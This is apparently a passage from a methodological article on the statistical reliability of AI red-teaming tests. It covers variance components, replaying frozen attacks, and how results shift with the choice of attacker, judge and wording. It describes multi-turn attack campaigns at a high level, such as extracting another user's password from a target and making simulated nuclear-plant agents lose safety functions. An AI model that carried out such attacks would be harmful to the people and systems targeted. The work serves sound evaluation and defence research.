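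Researchers usually check reliability by repeating one configuration and seeing whether the ratings agree. Across the 12 combinations of model and wording, the median agreement between five runs was .93 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, a level most researchers would accept. But when differences between wordings and models also count as error, the generalizability coefficient for one rating is only .74.

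The two figures differ because an agreement check counts interactions as signal, while the generalizability coefficient counts them as error. If a model overrates a certain text in all five runs, the runs agree and the overrating looks like a property of the text. The variance due to the texts was 1.089. Interactions between texts and wordings, texts and models, and all three added 0.052, 0.154 and 0.072, and run-to-run variation added 0.108. Agreement is therefore 1.367 / 1.475, or .93, and the generalizability coefficient is 1.089 / 1.475, or .74.

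Kishore's D-study compares several ways to spend additional ratings:

| Wordings × models × runs | Ratings per text | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Five runs of one configuration raise the coefficient only to .78, because they reduce only the run-to-run variation. Four ratings spread over two wordings and two models raise it more. This advantage depends on the variances Kishore chose. If run-to-run variation had been the largest component, repeating runs would have been much more effective.

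The coefficient can also rise without new data. Treating the three models as fixed raises it from .93 to .98 for the design with four wordings, three models and one run, because the interaction between texts and models then counts as part of the universe score. This is legitimate as long as the claim is only about how these three models rate the texts. A red-team report can fix its judge in the same way, but its success rate then means "successful according to this judge".

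Kishore also simulated a bias in which the models gave longer texts higher scores than human raters did. Such a bias goes undetected and raises the coefficient, because it is a stable difference between texts.

### Pass/fail outcomes

A single campaign produces a success or a failure, not a percentage. Adding effects to a probability can give impossible values below 0 or above 1, so for single outcomes researchers usually work with log-odds. The odds of a success with probability P are P / (1 − P), and the natural logarithm of the odds, called the logit, can take any value. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use such a model to analyse leaderboards for AI agents. Adapted to the red-team test, it is:

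logit(P) = μ + t + w + s + tw + ts + ws + tws

The model has no run term because the outcome is itself a random draw with probability P. Equivalently, a campaign succeeds whenever the sum on the right plus a random number from the standard logistic distribution is above zero. The variance of that distribution, π²/3 or about 3.29, serves as the residual variance. The choice of model fixes this value, so it doesn't have to be estimated.

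A single outcome therefore carries little information. If targets differ with a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, roughly the distance between success rates of 27% and 50%, one campaign has a reliability of at most 1 / (1 + 3.29), or 0.23. Forty independent campaigns per target would raise this to 0.92 if there were no other source of error. Pass/fail noise averages out quickly, so in a test of reasonable size the interactions are often the larger source of error.

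The scale also affects whether a phrasing's effect cancels when targets are compared. A phrasing that adds 1 to the log-odds for every target raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but one of 5% only to 12.5%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the two targets grows from 45 to about 61 percentage points. A pure main effect in log-odds therefore looks partly like an interaction in percentages. For the same reason, coefficients from the two scales aren't comparable.

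### Why endless repetition leaves a ceiling

Hardy and colleagues' main dataset contains 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, made by 54 models working through 13 scaffolds. They calculated reliability for two objects of measurement, the complete system (one model in one scaffold) and the underlying model. Depending on the benchmark, the generalizability coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for underlying models.

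An advantage that comes from a good match between model and scaffold is part of what someone wants to measure when choosing a system to deploy, but it is error when they want to know which model is better in general, even though the data are the same. Likewise, a red-team test of a chatbot with its filters and system message may give a reliable result about that product but a poor one about the model inside it.

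Hardy and colleagues also prove that adding tasks can't remove this error. For one benchmark, with m for models, i for tasks and a for scaffolds, the coefficient for models is:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(im)/n_i + σ²(ma)/n_a + (π²/3)/(n_i × n_a))

As the number of tasks n_i grows, the terms divided by it shrink towards zero, but σ²(ma)/n_a doesn't change. The coefficient therefore approaches an upper limit of σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(ma)/n_a). On the nine benchmarks, an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the coefficient by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

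The proof is simple algebra and holds for any test with this structure, but the value of each ceiling is less certain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, which is very few for estimating how much scaffolds matter. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated reliability of the model ranking from one scaffold to another was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

In the invented red-team example, the coefficient would approach 100 / 130, or 0.77, as the tester added runs with one phrasing and one attacker seed. If each run used a new seed, it would approach 100 / 120, or 0.83. When a score is compared with a threshold, its standard error could not fall below 6 points, the square root of σ²(w) + σ²(tw), until the tester used a second phrasing.

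Judges impose a similar ceiling. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed about 350,000 scores that language models gave to AI systems' answers. With one judge, the ceiling is σ²(t) / (σ²(t) + σ²(tj)), where tj is the interaction between the system being scored and the judge. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.600 with nine judges admitted, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. It was 0.798 with only the six current judges. The questions were the same, so the difference came entirely from which judges were admitted. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the tester states the universe of conditions it covers.

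Adding questions also becomes wasteful as the coefficient nears its ceiling. When Anand used MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, one judge needed 77 questions to reach a coefficient of 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78, and couldn't reach 0.80 with any number of questions. With 30 questions, two judges reached 0.75 and three reached 0.78.

### When the targets are about equally safe

Both coefficients have the variance between targets in the numerator, so they depend on which targets the tester compares. If the targets are very similar, even a small error is large compared with the differences between them, so the coefficient is low. Psychologists call this range restriction.

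Suppose several targets have universe scores close to 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each measured rate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If there are no shared effects, both coefficients are 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or 0.26, which is very low by the usual standards. But if the pass mark is 5%, a typical target is six standard errors below it, so the tester can still pass it with confidence.

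If the targets' universe scores instead have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is 5 points, the coefficient is 100 / 125, or 0.80, even though the error is ten times as large as before. This test ranks the targets fairly well, but it can't support passing a target with a measured rate of 20% when the pass mark is 25%, because that rate is only one standard error below the mark.

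A threshold verdict therefore needs the standard error σ(Δ), in percentage points, next to any coefficient. This includes the dependability coefficient, which is meant for absolute levels but also depends on the spread of the targets. In 1977, Brennan and Michael Kane proposed an index for pass/fail tests that adds (μ − λ)², the squared distance between the average score μ and the pass mark λ, to σ²(t) in both the numerator and the denominator. For the group near 2%, this raises the coefficient from 0.26 to 0.97. However, the index describes the group as a whole, so a target close to the pass mark still needs its own standard error.

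For comparisons, Anand recommends reporting the minimum detectable difference, which is about 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)) for a 95% level. The formula doesn't contain σ²(t), so the spread of the targets doesn't affect the result directly. For the group near 2%, the minimum detectable difference is 1.4 points. The tester can report that the test can't separate targets whose rates differ by less than that, which is more useful than calling the whole test unreliable.

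Range restriction is common when people compare the best current models. Differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in MT-Bench scores among Anand's 42 systems, which ranged from 2024 models to current ones, but 2.8% among ten current frontier models. On questions Anand had selected because systems answered them differently, the figure fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. A single judge would put two adjacent systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

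In red-teaming, the choice of attacker can also restrict the range of scores. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the attacker, the safety-trained targets' scores fell into a narrow band, and the differences the test was meant to measure mostly disappeared. An attacker that almost never succeeds would cause the same problem at the other end of the scale. *Reliability*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, explains why using the variance of a single pass/fail outcome, P(1 − P). When P is near 0% or 100%, this variance is tiny, so the measured rate is precise, but nearly every outcome is the same and gives little information about which target is more vulnerable.

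The coefficient may be very uncertain when there are few targets. Shavelson and Webb call the instability of estimated variance components the theory's Achilles heel, and the variance between the objects of measurement is typically among the hardest to estimate. Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for a combined safety score over the four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, using tens of thousands of scored responses but only a handful of models. Even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate, while the interval for the minimum detectable difference was only about 7% either way. A tester with two or three targets will usually learn more from the standard error of the difference between them than from either coefficient.

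## Designing and fitting a pilot study of the attack pipeline

To use the formulas of generalizability theory, a tester needs variance components for their own attacker, target and judge. They can estimate these with a pilot study, a version of the test with repetition at every level: several phrasings of each goal, several campaigns per phrasing, several replays of each finished attack, and a second run on another day. The pilot can be small. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), a small pilot pointed to broadly the same improvements as a full study eight times its size.

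### What to settle before the first campaign

If the claim is about a larger population of goals, the tester should draw the pilot's goals at random from a longer list. Picking the goals that look most promising raises the success rate and hides how much goals differ.

The judge's version, its instructions and the cut-off for success have to stay the same throughout, and the tester should choose them before seeing any results. This matters even when a program does the judging, as in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026). In each campaign in that benchmark, an attacker has up to 15 rounds to get a forbidden output, such as another user's password, from a target that has no memory of earlier rounds. By the original checks, 25 of 315 campaigns succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 of 315 against GPT-5.4. A broader check, which scanned the whole output, found 48 and 34 successes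 in the same transcripts. Although the original gap was well within chance, the broader check reversed the models' order, so a tester who chose between the checks after seeing the results could decide which model looked more secure.

Budgets, including the turn limit and the number of retries, need the same treatment. Jain and colleagues found success rates of 0% to 1% across targets when they counted only the first round of each campaign, and 8% to 17% when they counted all 15. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

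### Writing and checking the phrasings

Each goal needs at least two phrasings, and preferably three, that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. Kishore suggests varying the order of the instructions and the role they give the model, for example, and asking two experts to confirm that the versions are equivalent before collecting data. Messing keeps the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method constant. For a red-team goal, that means every version has the same harmful behaviour, scenario facts and tools.

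A single faulty phrasing can account for most of the variance in the results. Messing gave models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with five wordings of the instructions. One wording didn't ask for a letter as the answer, and many of the responses to it were so long that they were cut off. Differences in wording made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score when that wording was excluded, but would have made up 70% if it had been included and the truncated answers marked wrong. In red-teaming, the equivalent is a phrasing that makes the attacker refuse or misread the goal. Running one trial campaign per phrasing and reading the transcripts is an easy way to find such faults.

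The number of phrasings needed depends on whether the goals share them. If each of 40 goals has its own three phrasings, each goal gives two independent comparisons, or 80 in all. If the tester writes three phrasings of the attacker's general instructions and uses them for every goal, there are only two independent comparisons, however many goals there are. Kishore's recommendation of six to ten phrasings applies to shared instructions like these.

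### Why the attacker and the target can't simply be crossed

The tester then runs two or more independent campaigns for each phrasing, in random order, so that one phrasing doesn't get all the hours when the server is quiet.

Ideally, a G-study would cross attacker seeds with target seeds and estimate a separate variance component for each. This works for a fixed list of prompts, because the target's answers don't change them. In an adaptive campaign, the crossing fails after the first reply, because a different answer from the target leads the attacker to send a different second message, as in the Nevada scenario. Two campaigns with the same attacker seed therefore soon become different attacks.

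A tester who runs both models on their own hardware could still fix both seeds and test every pairing of attacker seed and target seed, but the average for any one attacker seed would mean little. A seed fixes only the random numbers, and the same random numbers produce different text when the conversation is different. Most of the variation would probably appear in the interaction between the two seeds.

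The attacker's reactions to earlier attempts also matter. Jain and colleagues compared their usual attacker with one that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the target's replies, giving each 15 attempts per campaign. The attacker with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 campaigns, and the one without it succeeded in none of 36. Success that relies on the history depends on both the attacker's choices and the replies the target happened to give, and no analysis of the finished campaigns can separate the two effects.

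### Replaying finished attacks

Replays partly separate the attacker's randomness from other sources of variation. The tester saves everything the attacker sent, including any tool results it invented, and resends it unchanged to the target several times. The attacker no longer makes any choices, so differences between replays come from the target's sampling, the serving software and the judge. The tester can have some of the replay transcripts judged twice to see how much of the variation comes from the judge.

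The remaining variation between campaigns with the same phrasing reflects both the attacker's choices and the target's replies that steered them. Calling it "attacker variance" would attribute some of the target's contribution to the attacker.

A tester can replay a multi-turn attack in two ways. The first is to resend all the attacker's messages in order and let the target answer each one afresh. Later messages may then refer to advice the target didn't give this time, which can make the attack look weaker than it was. The second is to restore the recorded conversation up to the decisive reply and resample only that reply. This keeps the conversation coherent but leaves out the chance variation in earlier replies. The two methods give different variances, so the tester should use one throughout and state which.

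In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) replayed 149 whole recorded attack sessions against four models. Each target was a team of AI agents running a simulated nuclear power plant, and an attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function. Success rates ranged from 8.7% to 12.1% across the models. About a third of the sessions defeated at least one model and none defeated all four, which they interpret as nearly separate sets of weaknesses. But luck could produce the same pattern. If every session had an independent 10% chance of defeating each model, 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) would defeat at least one and almost none would defeat all four. Replaying each session several times against the same model would show which explanation is right.

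Frozen attacks also bias comparisons between targets. Lee and colleagues warn that their recordings may be biased towards the weaknesses of the model they were developed against, and that replays can't show how a target would fare against an attacker adapting to it. Jain and colleagues found that attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Replays are therefore a good way to measure the variation caused by a target's sampling, but comparing targets under adaptive attack requires new campaigns against each.

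To estimate a variance component, the tester has to replay failed attacks as well as successful ones. Jain and colleagues froze 62 successful attacks and replayed each three times against the same target, and 67.2% of the replays succeeded. That figure alone doesn't give a variance component, because they didn't replay the failures, some of which might have worked on another try. A live campaign also stops at its first success, so a lucky reply counts as a success even if the attack later fails on replay. The live success rate remains the result of the test, and the tester uses the replays to explain its variance.

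### Repeating the run on another day

Providers update models without notice, and server load changes by the hour, so the tester should repeat the campaigns on another day and replay some of the first day's attacks alongside them. If the old attacks succeed less often than they did when replayed on the first day, by more than chance would explain, then the target, its serving software or the judge has changed. If they succeed as often as before but the new campaigns do worse, the attacker is the more likely cause.

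Repeating the whole run without replays measures only the total variation. *AMT-X* (2026) reports three runs of a red-team pipeline under identical settings, with 28, 29 and 33 full successes out of 42 attacks. It attributes the differences to chance in the attacker's and the target's text, but the data can't show how much each contributed.

### A constructed example

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to jointly estimate the effects of attacker seed, target sampling, phrasing and run. Messing's study comes closest. In its analysis of a safety benchmark, three judges scored 141 responses from four models, and differences involving the judges dominated. But the prompts were fixed, so there was no attacker variation to measure.

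The following example is therefore hypothetical. One target has a true success rate of 20%. An outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160. The judge is fixed and there is no day effect. The example also assumes that a live campaign succeeds as often as a replay of its attack, which a real tester would have to check.

| Component | Symbol | Variance | Share |
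|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | σ²(g) | 0.040 | 25% |
| Phrasings within goals | σ²(w) | 0.016 | 10% |
| Campaigns within phrasings | σ²(c) | 0.048 | 30% |
| Replays and residual | σ²(r) | 0.056 | 35% |
| Total | | 0.160 | 100% |

These are variances of single outcomes, calculated on proportions, so they aren't on the same scale as the earlier variances for whole runs, which are in squared percentage points.

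The tester can estimate all four components by counting how often pairs of outcomes disagree. With outcomes of 0 and 1, the squared difference between two outcomes is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. The squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance, so half the disagreement rate estimates that variance.

| Pair of outcomes | Second succeeds if the first did | Pairs that disagree | Half of that |
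|---|---|---|---|
| Two replays of one attack | 72% | 11.2% | 0.056 |
| Two campaigns, same phrasing | 48% | 20.8% | 0.104 |
| Two phrasings, same goal | 40% | 24.0% | 0.120 |
| Two goals | 20% | 32.0% | 0.160 |

Two replays of one attack differ only in the replay, so the first row gives the replay variance, σ²(r) = 0.056. Two campaigns with the same phrasing differ in both the campaign and the replay, so the second row, 0.104, includes both variances. The campaign variance is therefore 0.104 − 0.056 = 0.048. The same subtraction for the next two rows gives 0.120 − 0.104 = 0.016 for phrasings and 0.160 − 0.120 = 0.040 for goals.

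Without replays, the tester would know only the 0.104. With one campaign per phrasing, the tester couldn't separate the campaign component from the phrasing component. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends a simpler split for AI agents, into differences between tasks and inconsistency within a task. That split would give 0.040 and 0.120 here, but it wouldn't show whether adding phrasings, campaigns or replays would help most.

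The 72% in the first row is slightly higher than the 67.2% that Jain and colleagues measured. Monteuuis and colleagues count an attack as successful only if every one of k evaluations labels the response harmful. In this example, requiring two successful replays out of two would lower the success rate from 20% to 14.4% (0.20 × 0.72).

### Choosing an estimator

Analysis of variance does the same subtraction using averages. Suppose the pilot has 40 goals, each with three phrasings, three campaigns per phrasing and four replays per campaign, for a total of 360 campaigns and 1,440 replays. For each level, the tester calculates a mean square, which measures how far the averages at that level scatter around the average one level up, multiplied by the number of outcomes in each average. In the constructed example, the expected values are:

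| Level | Expected mean square | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Replays | σ²(r) | 0.056 |
| Campaigns | σ²(r) + 4σ²(c) | 0.248 |
| Phrasings | σ²(r) + 4σ²(c) + 12σ²(w) | 0.440 |
| Goals | σ²(r) + 4σ²(c) + 12σ²(w) + 36σ²(g) | 1.880 |

The campaign component is then (0.248 − 0.056) / 4 = 0.048, and the phrasing component is (0.440 − 0.248) / 12 = 0.016. The Stanford chapter *Reliability* describes this method as the least demanding of the common methods but also the crudest.

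A linear mixed model treats each outcome as an overall average plus random effects for the goal, the phrasing and the campaign, and estimates how much each effect varies. In the R package lme4, the model for this pilot is `success ~ 1 + (1|goal) + (1|goal:phrasing) + (1|goal:phrasing:campaign)`. On Kishore's complete simulated data, this kind of model and analysis of variance gave estimates that agreed to three decimals. The mixed model handles missing data better. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no variance component changed by more than 0.001.

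Both methods treat zeros and ones as ordinary measurements. The estimates are still usable, but the standard confidence intervals assume normally distributed effects. A safer way to get intervals is to resample whole goals with replacement, refit the model each time and see how much the estimated components vary.

Logistic mixed models are designed for pass/fail data, because they add the random effects to the log-odds of success. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes them, for benchmarks. In its tests with 22 language models, this approach gave narrower intervals than plain averages did when estimating performance on a larger population of questions. It requires more assumptions, though the tester can check some of them. Part of the gain may come from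 having 22 models answer every question, which isn't possible in a pilot with one target.

These statistical models also separate the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question. NIST gives the example of two sets of questions, on each of which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the language models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, the difficulty varied less, but the language models were less consistent on each question. Extra repetitions would therefore help more with the fallacy questions, and extra questions would help more with the table problems.

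The tester has to convert the components of a logistic model from log-odds before using them in formulas for success rates, for example by simulating many campaigns from the fitted model. The choice of scale can change the smaller components considerably. When Messing refitted the MMLU data with a logistic model, the share due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, while the share due to differences between questions within a subject changed only from 72.2% to 71.4%.

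### Bayesian models for pass/fail data

Three or four replays give little information about a single attack. A Bayesian hierarchical model handles this by pulling each estimate towards its group's average, most strongly where there is little data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides such models in a software package from the UK's AI Security Institute. The tester states which values are plausible before seeing the data (the prior) and gets a full range of plausible values for every component.

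One of their examples is close to a red-team pilot. They ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly. A beta-binomial model, which gives each group of repeats its own success probability, fit better. In a pilot, each campaign's replays would form one such group, and the spread of success probabilities across groups would represent the variation between campaigns. The constructed example shows a similar pattern, since a success rate of 20% and a reproduction rate of 72% imply that a minority of attacks work most of the time and the others hardly ever work.

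The software fits the model by running several independent chains of random draws. Luettgau and colleagues advise simulating data from the prior before fitting, to see whether the simulated data make sense, and checking afterwards that the chains agree.

Their example priors aren't suitable to copy. Several put 95% of the weight on standard deviations below about 0.2 in log-odds, which is roughly 3 percentage points when the success rate is 20%. In the constructed example, the standard deviation between phrasings of the same goal is 12.6 percentage points (√0.016). With little data, such a prior would shrink the estimated variation between phrasings almost to zero. Their rule for comparing models also needs caution. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but this can also happen because one interval is very wide.

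For most pilots, it makes sense to fit the linear mixed model first, because its components are already in the right units, and then fit a logistic or beta-binomial model to the same data. If the largest component differs between the two models, the pilot is probably too small to identify it.

### Negative estimates and rates near zero

Analysis of variance estimates a variance component by subtracting one noisy number from another, so the estimate can be negative even though a variance can't. With 10 goals instead of 40, the estimate for phrasing would be negative in about 8% of pilots, by the usual normal approximation, although the true value is 0.016. The lme4 package would report zero in those cases. Neither result means that phrasing doesn't matter. It is better to report the component as too small for this pilot to detect and to plan with the upper end of its interval. *Reliability*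 explains that the standard chi-square reference is also wrong for formal tests of a component, because zero is the lowest possible value. For a single component, it makes the p-value twice as large as it should be.

A pilot with a low success rate provides little information for estimating the variance components. At a rate of 2%, the total variance is 0.0196, and about 29 of the 1,440 replays would succeed, perhaps all from a handful of attacks. If nothing succeeds, analysis of variance estimates every component as zero, a logistic model has no finite estimate of the average, and a Bayesian model mostly returns its prior. The tester can run the pilot on a more vulnerable version of the target or with a larger budget, but the resulting variance estimates may not apply to the real test.

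### Missing campaigns

Mixed models can handle campaigns that are missing at random, but campaigns are often missing for systematic reasons. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents five times in each configuration. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished within the time limit and others didn't. The paper reports the completion rate separately from the scores of the completed runs, which is a good practice for a pilot to follow. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), the software didn't retry when the provider reported an overload, which lowered Claude's completion rate for reasons unrelated to its ability.

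The tester should retry campaigns that fail for technical reasons and count an attacker's refusal as a failed campaign, since the attacker is part of the pipeline. If some results are still missing, it helps to calculate the success rate with all of them counted as losses, and again with all of them counted as wins. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organised, 838 of 18,422 campaigns were unusable because the target's software failed. Attackers won 19.6% of the rest. The rate would be 18.7% with the unusable campaigns counted as losses and 23.2% with them counted as wins.

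### Facets with three or four levels

A variance estimated from three levels is based on only two independent comparisons, so even without other noise, its 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. With ten levels, it runs from about half to 3.3 times. In Kishore's simulation, the variance between four shared wordings was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996, and the variance between three models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The intervals were this wide despite 7,200 ratings because the ratings covered only four wordings and three models.

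Running the pilot on two days gives only one comparison between days, which can reveal a large change but can't measure how much results usually vary from day to day. It is also hard to include many judges or attacker models. With only three of either, Kishore would treat them as fixed, and the tester can report the success rate for each.

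## How much results change with the attacker

In the constructed example, differences between campaigns with the same phrasing made up 30% of the variance, but that figure was invented, and the share in real tests may be larger or smaller. Several studies show roughly how much results change when the same attacker tries again, although in most of them the target's replies varied too. Using another attacker model, or giving the same model different information before it starts, can change the result much more than a rerun does.

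### Running the same attacker again

The cleanest data come from *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, in which four language models tried to break into a server rather than an AI model. The server had three known weaknesses, and each model attacked it in 100 runs. The server always behaved the same way, so differences between runs of one model came from the attacker, apart from small effects such as tools timing out.

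GPT-4o-mini exploited all three weaknesses in 56 runs, two in 38 and one in 6. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three in 85 runs and two in 7. In the other 8 it found nothing, because it gave up when its first scan wrongly suggested that the server was offline. A tester who ran Gemini once would therefore have had an 8% chance of finding none of the server's three weaknesses.

The attackers' routes varied even more than their results. GPT-4o-mini went through the attack phases in 98 different orders across its 100 runs, and no two of its 56 full successes followed the same order. Gemini used 48 different orders. Part of this gap may be due to run length, since GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 steps per run and Gemini 16, and longer runs have more chances to diverge. Very different transcripts can end in the same outcome, so diverse transcripts alone don't make a success rate unreliable.

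These figures may understate how much a free-running attacker varies, because both models ran at a temperature of 0.3 and the controlling software prompted them to move on whenever they got stuck.

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, instead attacked an AI agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Their attacker was Go-Explore, a search algorithm that records the situations it has reached and returns to them to try something new. They compared two versions that differed in how the search decided whether it had seen a situation before, and ran each with the same five random seeds. Each run produced between 0 and 16 findings. One version averaged 1.8 findings with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the other 4.6 with a standard deviation of 6.0. The difference of 2.8 has a standard error of about 3, so the experiment can't show which version is better.

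The second version's higher average comes from a single seed. Seed 42 gave 16 findings, while the other four seeds gave 7 between them, an average of 1.75, which is almost the same as the first version's. Most of the paper's other experiments used only seed 42. From one of these, Bhatt and colleagues conclude that giving the search bonus points for promising behaviour cut its findings by 94%, from 16 to 1. But 16 was an outlier, and one finding is unremarkable compared with the 1.75 that the other seeds averaged without bonus points. The number of tool calls also fell, from 84 to 7, but that comparison uses the same single seed.

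Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of findings were false alarms, so an average of 4.6 findings would contain only about one real attack. The seed also can't explain all of the variation that the paper attributes to it, because other things changed between runs. The target sampled its replies at a temperature of 0.7, and each run stopped after a fixed time, so a slow server would have allowed fewer attempts. In another of their experiments, three simple agents made 7, 0 and 0 findings even though they all used seed 42.

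### Comparing the spread with chance

Chance alone can produce a large gap between repeats. The three identical runs in *AMT-X* had success rates of 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6% on the same 42 attacks. If every attack had an independent 71.4% chance of success (the average of the three runs), the standard deviation between runs would be √(0.714 × 0.286 / 42), or 7.0 percentage points, and the best and worst of three runs would differ by about 11.8 points on average. The observed standard deviation was 6.3 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 11.9.

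The results therefore fit binomial chance almost perfectly, but three runs are too few to confirm this. The usual 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 40 points.

Chance still matters for what *AMT-X* concludes from the runs. It compares the attack without its last phase, which had a success rate of 71.4%, with the best of the three full runs, at 78.6%. It takes the gap as a sign that the last phase makes the target's answers more usable, but acknowledges that the comparison gives an upper bound. The three full runs also averaged exactly 71.4%, so there may be no gap.

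The spread between runs also depends on how success is defined. The rates above count only answers with complete, usable detail. Under a more lenient definition, the same three runs had 42, 41 and 41 successes out of 42. These results vary much less only because nearly every attack succeeded.

The social-engineering benchmark from the first section, presented in *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), also had three repeats in each of six conditions. *SEA* attributes the variation to the attacker alone, although the targets (GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Qwen3-8B) may have contributed too. In three of the conditions, another language model played accomplices who backed up the attacker's story, which added another source of randomness. Replaying the attacker's recorded messages would show whether the target makes the same tool calls each time.

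The repeated runs varied less than binomial chance would predict in every condition. Judging by the reported rates, each run had only six or ten tasks. With so few tasks, independent attempts with equal chances of success would give standard deviations of 11 to 20 points. Averaging the variances across the six conditions gives an observed standard deviation of 8 points, compared with an expected 15.

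This is probably because the tasks weren't equally hard. As in the 40-goal example, the binomial formula includes variation from differences in difficulty, which doesn't arise when the same tasks are rerun. The formula therefore gives the largest spread that reruns of independent tasks can have at a given average rate, so a tester who uses it to judge reruns of a fixed set of goals will usually expect too much variation.

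If the six conditions are typical, rerunning all 160 of the benchmark's Chinese tasks would change a target's rate by only about 2 points. That is small compared with the range in He and colleagues' results, from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B. But GPT-5.4's rate was 18.1%, or 29 successful attacks compared with 27 for GPT-6, and a difference that small could come from rerunning alone.

### What reruns do to a comparison

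Gautam and colleagues used SimpleAudit to compare two models that a Norwegian public agency might consider, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 scenarios with ten runs each. Scores go from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. At the largest size, Borealis averaged 43.7 and Gemma 37.6, with standard deviations between runs of 5.0 and 4.9 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply that Gemma would score higher in about 19% of comparisons that used one run of each model. With ten runs each, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 2.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

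They also measured how scores stabilize as runs are added. For safe targets, a scenario's score from a single run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points. Averaging nine runs reduced the difference to 0.9 points, and they conclude that ten runs are enough for their comparisons.

The second figure, 0.9, is much less informative than it looks, because nine of the ten runs are already in the average they are compared with. Leaving out one run moves the average by one-ninth of that run's distance from it. The 0.9 is therefore just the 8.3 divided by 9, and it would be the same however noisy the tool was relative to its true score. A better guide is the standard error of the ten-run average, which is about 3.5 points per scenario if scores are roughly normal. Averaging over many scenarios reduces it further, so ten runs may still be enough, but the 0.9 doesn't show that.

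### Choosing another attacker model

The server study also compares attackers, but only two of its four models can be compared fairly. Claude Sonnet 4 ran at a temperature of 1.0 because of an oversight, and provider outages cut many of its runs short. The smallest model, qwen2.5-coder, kept its whole conversation in memory, while the others kept only the most recent part. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini had the same temperature, memory limit and server. Gemini's rate of full success was 85% and GPT-4o-mini's was 56%, a difference of 29 percentage points (95% interval: 17 to 41).

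A single run of each attacker would usually not have shown this difference. Gemini would have succeeded and GPT-4o-mini failed 37% of the time, the reverse would have happened 8% of the time, and they would have tied the other 55% of the time.

The size of the gap also depends on the step limit. GPT-4o-mini failed 23 times because it reached the limit of 25 steps, and if all of those runs had succeeded with more steps, its success rate would have been 79%. Although its overall rate was lower than Gemini's, GPT-4o-mini got into the file server more often, in 98 runs compared with 85. It exploited the database weakness less often, in 69 runs compared with 92. Replacing one attacker with another may therefore change which weaknesses a tester finds, as well as how many.

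Gautam and colleagues studied the choice of attacker when the target is an AI model. Their targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in a normal version and one modified to stop refusing. The attackers and judges were Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 122 billion parameters, always at least as large as the target. The researchers later added GPT-5 as an attacker and judge. The first row of the table repeats the partial η² values given earlier, and the other rows show how those values change depending on which models are included.

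| Models included | Target | Attacker | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and modified targets | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| The same, with GPT-5 as an extra attacker and judge | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Normal targets only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Modified targets only | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

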